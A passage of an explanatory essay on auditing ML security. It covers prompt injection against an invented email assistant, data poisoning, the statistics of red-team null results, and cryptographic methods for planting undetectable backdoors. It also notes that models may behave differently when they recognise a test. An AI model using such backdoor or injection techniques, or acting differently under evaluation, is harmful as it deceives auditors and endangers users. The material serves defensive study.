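# When to audit the security of machine learning systems, and what counts as evidence that they are secure

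## What it means for a machine learning system to be secure

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. Developers choose a general mathematical structure, and an automatic procedure adjusts it until its outputs fit the example data well enough. Spam filters, face recognition systems and chatbots are all made this way. Security is a narrower property than quality, and concerns whether a system still meets its requirements when someone is trying to make it break them. Researchers call the study of such attacks, and of defences against them, adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies the attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

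In an invented example, a firm gives its employees an email assistant that reads incoming messages, drafts replies and sends them. The assistant is built around a large language model, which is trained to continue text. Ordinary software fetches the mail, searches the mailbox for earlier messages and passes finished replies to the mail server. The firm's most important security requirement is that no outsider may use the assistant to obtain mail that other people sent.

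### How such a system is made, and who can reach it

Most current models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how data pass through layers of connected units, where the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. When the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, so nobody sets them by hand. The finished model is, in effect, a very long list of numbers and the instructions for doing arithmetic with them.

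Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Developers of large language models gather text from all over the web, so anyone who can publish a page has some chance of getting it into the training data. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and put new content there, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. People who label examples have a more direct route. According to *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whoever creates, processes or labels the data directly influences the model's behaviour.

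Training runs on machines the developer owns or rents, and few outsiders have access to it. Someone with access, such as a dishonest employee, a contractor or the supplier of a code library, can alter the training program or the weights. They might leave a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen input or condition, the trigger, is present. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which doesn't require access to the developer's machines.

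The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Many organisations therefore fine-tune somebody else's model, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of examples suited to their own task. The firm in the example downloads a base model and fine-tunes it on ten thousand of its employees' old replies. The firm inherits whatever the maker of the base model put in, on purpose or by accident. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) lists 78 risks across nine components of a generic system and places the compromised base model among the top ten. Fine-tuning also adds a privacy problem, because the model's weights may now contain traces of the ten thousand replies.

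Someone then packages the model by writing its weights to a file and uploading the file or copying it to a server. At this point, an attacker can replace the file, or leave the weights unchanged and exploit how software saves and loads them. The NCSC guidance mentions the second method, along with attacks on the compiler that prepares a model to run.

Deployment connects the model to users, tools and other people's documents, and exposes the system to more strangers than any other stage. A user with ordinary access can try a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Someone with no access can try prompt injection, which means redirecting the model by hiding instructions in material it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gives the example of an applicant who might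 put invisible text in a CV telling a recruiter's screening model to approve it. The equivalent for the email assistant is a stranger's message that ends with an order, in white letters on a white background, to send back the last ten invoices.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's text as one stream. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers solved it by passing commands and data to the database separately. David C argues that a language model offers no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers can train a model to give priority to their own instructions, which makes attacks harder, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate those instructions from other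 text. He thinks the problem may never have a complete fix.

An attacker may also ignore the machine learning altogether. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, first published in 2020), the security technologist Bruce Schneier discusses the well-known trick of putting stickers on a stop sign so that a vision model classifies it as a speed limit sign. An attacker who has broken into the computer could far more easily swap the two labels in a file, and this would work even on a model that no sticker could fool. Flaws also arise where the parts of a system meet. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models, so more accurate models would not have fixed them.

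### Threat models, vulnerabilities and audits

No system withstands all of these possible attackers equally, so security engineers begin with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see, change and spend. For the email assistant, one threat model might describe a stranger who can send any number of messages, sees the replies, and knows nothing else about the system. Another might describe a contractor who helped prepare the fine-tuning data and who may succeed against a design that stops the stranger.

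The security of a machine learning system depends a good deal on what the attacker can see. Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also covers its weights and internal activity. Attacks that use the weights are stronger because the attacker can calculate which small changes to an input will move the output in the direction they want. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate this through many queries.

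The attacker's goal can vary just as much. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks on availability, integrity and privacy, and add misuse for generative models. An attacker could target the email assistant's availability with a message that sends it into an endless task, its integrity with one that makes it misreport what a supplier wrote, or privacy with one that extracts the invoices. Misuse would be an employee getting the assistant to write fraudulent letters.

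A vulnerability is a property of a system that an attacker could use to break a stated security requirement, whether or not anyone has. Exploitation is an attacker's use of a vulnerability, which may happen years after the vulnerability appears, or never. Whether a property counts as a vulnerability depends on the stated requirements. If the firm had never asked that mail stay private, the assistant's tendency to hand over invoices would be a nuisance and perhaps a scandal, but not a vulnerability, because it would break no stated requirement. Vulnerabilities can also arise without malice. Many of the risks that McGraw and colleagues describe are design flaws that well-meaning engineers introduced and attackers can use.

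A security audit is a systematic examination of a system against stated security requirements, which may include tests, inspection and review of records. By long custom in the field, a system's designers should not be its only auditors. Evtimov and colleagues give the usual reason, that independent reviewers catch what designers miss.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose the assistant handles 99.99 per cent of ordinary mail correctly. This figure is an average over the firm's normal traffic, but an attacker can choose which message to send. Let A be the set of all messages the attacker can write and send, and let p(x) be the probability that the assistant leaks mail when it receives message x. (This is a probability even for a fixed message, because a language model's output is usually partly random.) The assistant's security then depends on the largest value of p(x) over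 all x in A.

If a single message works every time, that maximum is 1. The average doesn't change, because a message with that exact wording might never appear in honest correspondence. But an attacker who finds the message can send it to every employee in the firm on the same afternoon.

Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction, describing accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. Systems that developers optimise for accuracy alone tend to be less robust, and making a system more robust may reduce its accuracy. A "robust accuracy" score, which measures how often a model is right under a chosen kind of attack, comes closer to what the firm needs to know. But it fixes the attacker's methods in advance, as Evtimov and colleagues object, and real attackers change their methods.

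The worst case here means the worst that the attacker in the threat model can do, so the threat model has to include the attacker's budget. Perfect security is usually out of reach for ordinary software too, so engineers aim to make an attack take more effort than it is worth, a principle they call work factor. Finding a message that makes the model fail might take a stranger five attempts or five million. If a firm cuts strangers off after a few suspicious messages, a search that needs five million attempts becomes hopeless, even though the model itself is no better.

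### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

People write each step of ordinary software. If a mail program must refuse attachments over twenty megabytes, a line of code contains that limit, and a reviewer can find the line and compare it with the requirement. Ordinary programs have plenty of bugs, and large ones are hard to read, but the code determines what the program does, so a reviewer can in principle check it against a specification.

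The email assistant has no line of code for "ignore orders from strangers". Any tendency it has to ignore them is spread over its weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of such models as poorly understood. People who depend on open-source software can often audit it for flaws, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that they may not be able to audit a model for a flaw encoded in its weights. There are also far too many possible inputs to test them all. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for security in machine learning* quotes an NCSC researcher who lists the inability to verify models under all input conditions among the technology's weaknesses.

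Even if a reviewer could read the model's weights perfectly, they would have no definition of correct behavior to compare them with. The assistant exists to answer messages like "Please send me the March invoice again", but a thief might send the same words. Whether the request is legitimate depends on who is asking and what they already have, and no one has a rule that sorts all such messages correctly. With such a rule, the firm would have little need for a learned model. Evtimov and colleagues found the same problem in other kinds of system. Developers normally protect software by making it reject invalid input, but for many learning systems nobody has a precise definition of valid input. For instance, a car's vision module should ignore a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, but the usual training sets do not even label printed signs separately from real ones.

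If the assistant leaks an invoice, there are several possible causes. The weights may contain a backdoor from the base model. The fine-tuning data may have included replies in which employees forwarded invoices to anyone who asked, and the model learned to do the same. Or the model may have behaved acceptably, but the mailbox search returned the wrong customer's file. These failures can look identical from the outside, and fixing one doesn't fix the others.

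### Three claims about the email assistant

Suppose the assistant has run for two years and a customer asks whether it is secure. The firm could give three quite different answers.

The firm might say that it knows of no exploitation. That would be true if nobody had ever attacked the assistant, but also if a competitor had been collecting invoices since the first month and the firm kept no record of what the assistant sent. Observing a system in normal operation therefore cannot confirm that it is secure, however long the observation lasts.

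The firm might instead say that testing found no break. Perhaps a team spent two weeks writing 2,000 hostile messages, and none of them made the assistant leak any mail. The customer learns more from this, because competent people were trying to break the assistant. But the result covers only the messages that team thought to write and the version of the assistant it tested, so the claim would still be true even if the next message would have worked.

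The remaining claim is that the system has been shown to be secure against a stated threat model, for instance that a stranger who can only send email cannot obtain other people's mail through the assistant. To support this claim, the firm needs an argument that covers everything such a stranger could send, including messages nobody has thought of. The firm has no such argument for the current assistant, but it could get one by changing the design. The surrounding software would give the model one incoming message at a time together with fixed instructions, allow it no mailbox search and no memory between messages, and send the reply only to the address the message came from. The reply would then depend only on the message, the instructions, the weights, and the random numbers used to choose words. If none of these contains anything from other people's mail, the reply cannot either.

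The argument assumes that prompt injection succeeds, and relies on there being nothing for the attacker to steal. The NCSC recommends similar safeguards, such as a layer of fixed rules over the model that blocks damaging actions even when a prompt asks for them, and David C endorses the principle that a model handling a stranger's text should have only that stranger's privileges. The assumptions still need checking. The surrounding code has to do what the design says, which a reviewer can establish by reading it. The firm also has to give up its fine-tuned model, because it was trained partly on old mail. The new assistant is less useful too, since it cannot look up the March invoice for a customer who really has lost it.

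The argument relies mainly on the ordinary software because the model can provide so little assurance. Vassilev and colleagues write that widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, which would hold however much computing power an attacker had, and that developers adopt defences mostly because they appear to work.

Even a sound argument of this kind covers only its threat model and its requirement. It doesn't cover a thief with an employee's password, who is outside the threat model, or a stranger who gets the assistant to promise a ruinous discount, since the requirement was about reading other people's mail. The firm could truthfully make this claim in the same week that it reported a known exploitation of the assistant by the thief. Conversely, the old design might stay vulnerable for another ten years without anyone exploiting it.

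## What a test that finds nothing can show

Researchers would call the 2,000 failed attacks on the email assistant a null result, meaning that a test for failures found none.

A single leaked invoice would have shown that the assistant was insecure, but no number of harmless replies can show that it is secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains that people who call something secure mean that certain bad things will never happen, which nobody can observe. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. Those years don't show that the password is safe, but they also don't refute the prediction that someone will guess it, because the prediction has no deadline. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, connect this difficulty with the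 philosophical problem of induction, in which the next swan may be black however many white ones people have seen.

Herley also argues that no observation can refute the claim that a defence is necessary. Suppose a consultant tells the firm that the assistant cannot be secure unless a filter screens incoming mail for suspicious phrases. To prove the consultant wrong, the firm would need to show that some system is secure without the filter, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. If the consultant had claimed instead that the filter is sufficient to stop prompt injection, one successful message would prove the claim wrong. New evidence can therefore never remove a defence from a firm's list, only add one. As an example of the result, Herley cites the advice to use a different random password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which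 is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

Weakening the claim to "the filter improves security" doesn't help much. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks, so equal outcomes don't show that lifeboats are useless. Herley proposes stating in advance when a defence should make a visible difference. The consultant could predict, for instance, that the assistant will obey fewer of 500 known injection messages with the filter than without it, and the firm can check that in an afternoon.

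Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, accepts that no method will ever certify a large system as free of flaws, but thinks security claims can still improve. The idea comes from the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, who described how scientific theories and even mathematical proofs improve when someone finds a counterexample. Developers protect a system with some technique, and other people, perhaps for a reward, look for attacks that still work. Each time someone finds one, the developers repair the system, work out why the technique missed the attack, and change the technique so that it would catch the most general form of that attack, before the search starts again.

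One of Böhme's cases is an image editor that Google shipped with its Android phones in 2018. Users could crop a picture before sharing it, but in 2023 researchers found that the part they had cropped out was still in the file. Years of testing whether the crop looked right would not have revealed this, because testers would have needed to know to check whether the removed part was gone from the file. Testers now know to check this, and can do so in any image editor.

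This reply seems right but limited, and it is compatible with Herley's argument. It concerns claims that a defence is sufficient, which counterexamples can refute, but it offers no way to discover that a defence was unnecessary. It also doesn't establish how much confidence the firm's customer should have in the present version after 2,000 failed attacks.

### Which failure rates a clean test can exclude

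If each test message independently has the same probability p of causing a failure, the assistant passes one message with probability 1 − p and all n messages with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if, at that rate, n tests would all come back clean less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline rate p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications, provided n is above 30.

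*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests of AI models. Kaur works at a security company's research lab, but the figures follow from short formulas that anyone can check with a calculator. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174.

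Now take a model whose true failure rate is one in 10,000. It passes the whole test with probability 0.9999⁵²⁰, which is 94.9 per cent. If people then use it a million times under the same conditions, it will fail about 100 times. Passing a system that in fact has the failure the test looked for is called false certification. Kaur calculated how often it happens for tests of several sizes:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
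|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. A tester needs 29,956 prompts to get the chance of false certification below 5 per cent for a failure rate of one in 10,000.

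The upper bound of 0.57 per cent means that any model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests. It doesn't mean that this model's rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 0.57 per cent, which would also depend on what people knew about the model beforehand. Nor is the bound an estimate of the rate, though cautious people sometimes use it as one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this kind of caution can lead to worse decisions later, and recommends being candid about prior knowledge instead. If the firm must choose between an assistant that passed 520 prompts and one that passed 5,200, the upper bounds make the first look ten times as dangerous, although the only known difference is that it was tested less. Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring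 the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make some of these side effects look more common than they are.

### How far a clean result should change an opinion

Kaur's main proposal is to compare how likely the clean result would be from a risky model and from an acceptable one. If the risky model fails at rate p₁ and the acceptable model at a lower rate p₀, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the risky model divided by its probability under the acceptable one, or ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

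Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the risky rate because safety reports often claim an improvement of that size. Suppose the tester runs 520 prompts and initially thinks the two models are equally likely.

- If the rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability that the model is the risky one falls from 50 per cent to 7 per cent.
- If they are 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls to 44 per cent.
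- If they are 0.01 per cent and 0.005 per cent, the ratio is 0.97 and the probability falls to 49 per cent.

A model that fails on 1 per cent of prompts should fail about five times in 520, so it would be surprising to see no failures. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would probably pass the same test, and so would one that fails half as often. Finding no failures in 520 prompts is therefore strong evidence that a model doesn't fail often, but almost no evidence about whether it has rare failures.

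It is hard to distinguish a model from one only twice as good. A clean result gives the strongest evidence against a given failure rate when the alternative is a model that never fails. In that case p₀ is zero and the ratio becomes (1 − p₁)ⁿ, which is the false certification rate in the table. For 520 prompts and a failure rate of one in 10,000, the ratio is still 0.95.

How small the ratio needs to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur describes a regulator who begins with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. This regulator should demand a ratio of at most 1/100. If the acceptable rate is half the risky rate, that takes 915 clean prompts when the risky rate is 1 per cent, 9,204 when it is 0.1 per cent, and 92,097 when it is 0.01 per cent.

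Kaur also argues that finding no failures can be stronger evidence than finding one. With 520 prompts, this happens when the risky model's failure rate is above roughly 1.3 in 1,000. The claim is correct but easy to misunderstand, because a single failure can also favour the acceptable model. If the rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, for example, the risky model would have failed about five times in 520 prompts. This reasoning works for deciding which of two average rates a model has, but the email assistant breaks its requirement if it has even one leak that an attacker can repeat. Kaur treats whether a model can produce the harmful output as a separate question. A reproduced failure shows that it can, while finding no failures is almost no evidence either way when failures are rare.

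### Hit rates, false alarms and what counts as one trial

The failure rate in these formulas depends on the model, but also on who wrote the prompts, how they scored the answers, and what they allowed the attacker to do. Kaur therefore replaces the two failure rates with two properties of the test. The hit rate, q₁, is the probability that the test reports a failure when the model is risky. The false alarm rate, q₀, is the probability that it reports one when the model is acceptable. A clean result from n independent runs then has the ratio ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ.

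In Kaur's invented figures, a team of attackers finds a failure in 90 per cent of risky models and reports one in 10 per cent of acceptable models. The team is therefore one ninth as likely to report nothing for a risky model as for an acceptable one (0.1/0.9). A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 answers without a failure to give the same ratio, if risky models fail on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable models on one in 2,000.

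Suppose a different team also has a 90 per cent hit rate but reports a failure in 85 per cent of acceptable models, perhaps because it counts every reply that mentions an invoice number as a leak. The ratio for one clean run is then 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, and five clean runs by this team are weaker evidence than one by the more careful team. If the false alarm rate were also 90 per cent, a clean run would be no evidence either way, since it would be equally likely with both kinds of model. A team's hit rate alone is therefore not enough to judge how strong its clean runs are as evidence.

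To measure the hit rate, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. The firm could prepare a copy of the email assistant that is known to leak, and give the attackers both versions without telling them which is which. If they extract nothing from the leaky copy, their failure to extract anything from the real one is little evidence that it is secure. Even ten successes in ten independent attempts on the control establish only that the hit rate is above 74 per cent, by the same 95 per cent convention. The flaw in the leaky copy may also be easier to exploit than a real one. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but that almost none publish the hit rates. The false alarm rate is even harder to measure, because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

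A model that recognises a test may behave differently under it than in ordinary use, which weakens a null result.

Testers also have to decide what counts as one of the n trials. With a fixed list of prompts, each prompt can be a trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, basing each one on the last reply, has run one trial, because the messages depend on each other and may all follow the same mistaken idea. For a second trial, someone else has to start from the beginning without the first expert's notes. Kaur considers counting such messages as separate trials the most likely way for testers to misuse the formulas in their own favour.

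For the email assistant, if the team's 2,000 messages were independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.15 per cent. If the team adapted its messages as it went along, they formed a single campaign, which counts as one trial. The upper bound after one clean trial is 95 per cent, so the result is compatible with almost any chance that the next team will succeed. A single campaign can still be good evidence, but only if a positive control has shown that such campaigns usually find a flaw when there is one.

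### What the formulas assume

Even fixed prompts are seldom independent. Test sets often contain many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of variations per template and ρ measures how strongly their outcomes are correlated. With 25 variations per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 2 per cent instead of 0.57. This correction is rough, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the dependence for exact work.

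Sampling several answers to each prompt causes a similar confusion. Kaur cites Anthropic's published test of Claude 2, in which the company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts (1.2 per cent) had a harmful answer. Users receive answers, but nobody can work out what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful, because the company counted only prompts.

The tester must also be able to recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial reporting no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. A team that checks the email assistant's replies only for attached invoices will miss a reply that gives the invoice amounts in a sentence.

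The assumption that test inputs resemble real ones is probably the hardest to defend. Suppose the assistant always leaks when it receives one kind of message and never leaks otherwise. If half of all real messages are of this kind but the test includes none, the test will find no leaks, however large it is, and the assistant will leak half the time in use. So a clean test places no limit on failures in use unless there is some reason to think the test messages resemble real ones.

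Kaur compared AdvBench and another standard test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The tests therefore don't represent ordinary use, though their designers never intended them to. How much they differ from real attacks is unknown, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. And attackers choose their messages, so even a perfect sample of last year's attacks would not justify applying the calculation to next year's.

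### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the test

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how likely a prompt is to get a harmful answer. Two prompts may both get a refusal, although one would get a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, use such differences in probability to predict failures that a test was too small to find.

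They begin with the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that a model's answer to that exact query shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate it by repeating the query many times. If they can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, they can also calculate how likely one particular harmful answer is, even if the model never gives it during testing.

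Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will include more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues found that these extremes grow in a regular way. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and measure the fraction of queries above each score. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this fraction falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, as extreme value theory predicts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the fraction of interest, such as one query in 100,000.

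In practice, the logarithm of the worst query's elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose, hypothetically, that the worst of 100 queries elicits a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm goes from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. Multiplying by two thirds twice more gives about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to elicit a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, although the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced none.

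To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the elicitation probabilities in Claude models from 2024, made forecasts from small samples, and compared the forecasts with the results for the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. The method underestimated the risk of the worst query 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did so 72 per cent of the time.

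Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key piece of the instructions. In that experiment, 75 per cent of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

"Within one order of magnitude" is a wide margin. A forecast of one success in 60 attempts would count as accurate if the true rate were one in 600 or one in six. The firm would still learn far more from such a forecast than from a clean score. With 900 clean queries, the rule of three can only exclude average success rates above about one in 300, and the firm can't use it to tell whether the worst of the next 90,000 queries will be nearly harmless or nearly certain to work.

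The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to the model, and they did not study changes in the kind of query people send. They tested the method only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, whereas popular models answer billions of queries. For the email assistant, the method could help predict how often a known family of injection messages would eventually get through, but not how often a family left out of the test would.

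### Estimating what automated testing has missed

Testers of ordinary software have a related problem. A fuzzer automatically generates inputs, often by making random changes to valid files, and runs other software on them to see whether it crashes. It may run for weeks and find nothing. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer is used in certifying the security of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so the company's researchers relied on their experience to decide when to stop.

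The Good-Turing estimator is a better basis for the decision. Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented it during their wartime work on the Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. If a naturalist has caught a thousand insects and many are the only one of their species in the catch, the naturalist should expect to find new species soon. If every species has turned up dozens of times, a new one is unlikely. The estimated probability that the next insect belongs to a new species is the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the number of insects caught.

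Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this to fuzzing, treating inputs as the insects and the paths they take through a program as the species. In one campaign, the fuzzer AFL tested a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours it had generated 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had turned up exactly once. The estimated probability that the next input would take a new path was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it had generated 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had turned up exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. A new kind of crash would count as a new species, so the estimate is also an upper bound on the probability that the next input reveals one.

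If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a much tighter bound on crashes, about 2 in 100 million after 24 hours. But the Good-Turing estimate has the advantage of measuring how much new behaviour the fuzzer is still discovering, which helps a tester decide when to stop. After 12 hours the tester could expect a new path every minute and a half, and after 24 hours only every 15 minutes. The fuzzer ran for a week and never found a crash.

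The estimator does not need software to behave continuously, because it only counts how often each behaviour appeared. This answers some engineers' doubt that anyone can generalise from tested inputs to untested ones in software. Böhme quotes John Rushby's argument that engineers can load a bridge at a few points and predict the rest because a bridge behaves continuously, whereas a program may behave perfectly on one input and disastrously on a neighbouring one.

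Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that we can't estimate the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by catching two samples and counting how many fish are in both. It is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and the method requires independent samples, which fuzzing doesn't provide.

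Telling vulnerabilities apart is a serious problem for anyone who wants to count how many remain, but it matters less for Böhme's estimate, which counts paths that software can identify automatically. The objection about independence applies to both. Fuzzers like AFL keep the inputs that reached new code and build further inputs from them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the probability of discovering a particular error therefore rises during a campaign, and proposed new estimators to allow for this. Estimates can also be too high. Parts of a program often run together, so one unusual input can reach many of them at once, and *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) reports that the standard estimator considerably overstates the remaining risk when it ignores this. In Böhme's original trials on six programs, the estimates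 became more accurate as the campaigns went on, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee the same for other programs.

Whichever estimator is used, the result covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and failures that the tester's tools can recognise. A tool that detects crashes will not detect that a program has sent a file to the wrong person. Böhme's later paper mentions Suricata, an open-source program that monitors networks for intruders. After years of fuzzing, someone reading its code found a one-line error that could let an attacker shut it down.

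For the email assistant, fuzzing works best on the ordinary software that fetches and decodes the mail. A language model does nearly the same calculations for every message, so the path through its code reveals little about which messages will make it leak. Testers could try sorting the model's replies into kinds and counting the kinds that appeared once. They would then have to decide when two odd replies are examples of the same flaw, the difficulty Spring describes.

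## Proofs that some hidden flaws cannot be found by inspecting the model

Cryptographers have proved that, for certain backdoors, no test, however much it is improved, can tell a backdoored model from a clean one when the auditor has only the finished model.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) began this line of work with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside provider to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it held back. But the provider has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and sells this service to applicants. They ask whether the bank could ever find out.

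### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor is defined as undetectable if an observer who is given a model can do hardly any better than guess whether it came from an honest or a dishonest trainer. The honest trainer runs the agreed training algorithm, while the dishonest one runs a modified version that produces a secret key along with the model. Whoever holds the key can alter inputs to exploit the model.

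How strong this property is depends on the observer:

- Under black-box undetectability, the observer has only black-box access to the model.
- Under white-box undetectability, the observer has white-box access and the training data as well. The observer's method must be efficient, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.
- Under statistical undetectability, the observer has the weights and unlimited computing power.

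Statisticians measure the last of these by total variation distance, the largest gap that any test can achieve between its hit rate on tampered models and its false alarm rate on untampered ones. If the distance is 0.02, an auditor who starts from even odds can be right at most 51 per cent of the time.

### Hiding a backdoor behind a digital signature

A digital signature scheme gives a signer a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid new signature in a feasible amount of time, even after seeing many valid ones.

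The dishonest provider adds a signature checker that runs alongside the loan model. It treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the low-order digits, as a possible signature. In ordinary applications the signature is invalid, and the system returns the original model's answer. When the signature is valid, the checker replaces that answer with whatever the provider wants.

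Even with years of testing, the bank would not see this model differ from the original unless it forged a signature. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes that they exist. Forecasting rare failures from near misses, as Jones and colleagues do, doesn't help either, because the model gives exactly the original's answer to every input without a valid signature.

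An auditor who has the weights might recognise the checker, because the construction is not designed to hide it, but still could not trigger it. Further training may not remove the checker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and does not change under gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

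To hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use models that contain random numbers by design. A "random Fourier features" model multiplies an input x by several lists of random numbers g₁, g₂ and so on, takes a cosine of each result, and adds up the cosines with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Its answer is the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where the bᵢ are random shifts. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. An honest trainer draws the lists gᵢ from a bell curve and leaves them alone.

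A dishonest trainer picks a secret key k, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input therefore shifts the quantity in the inner brackets by about a half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

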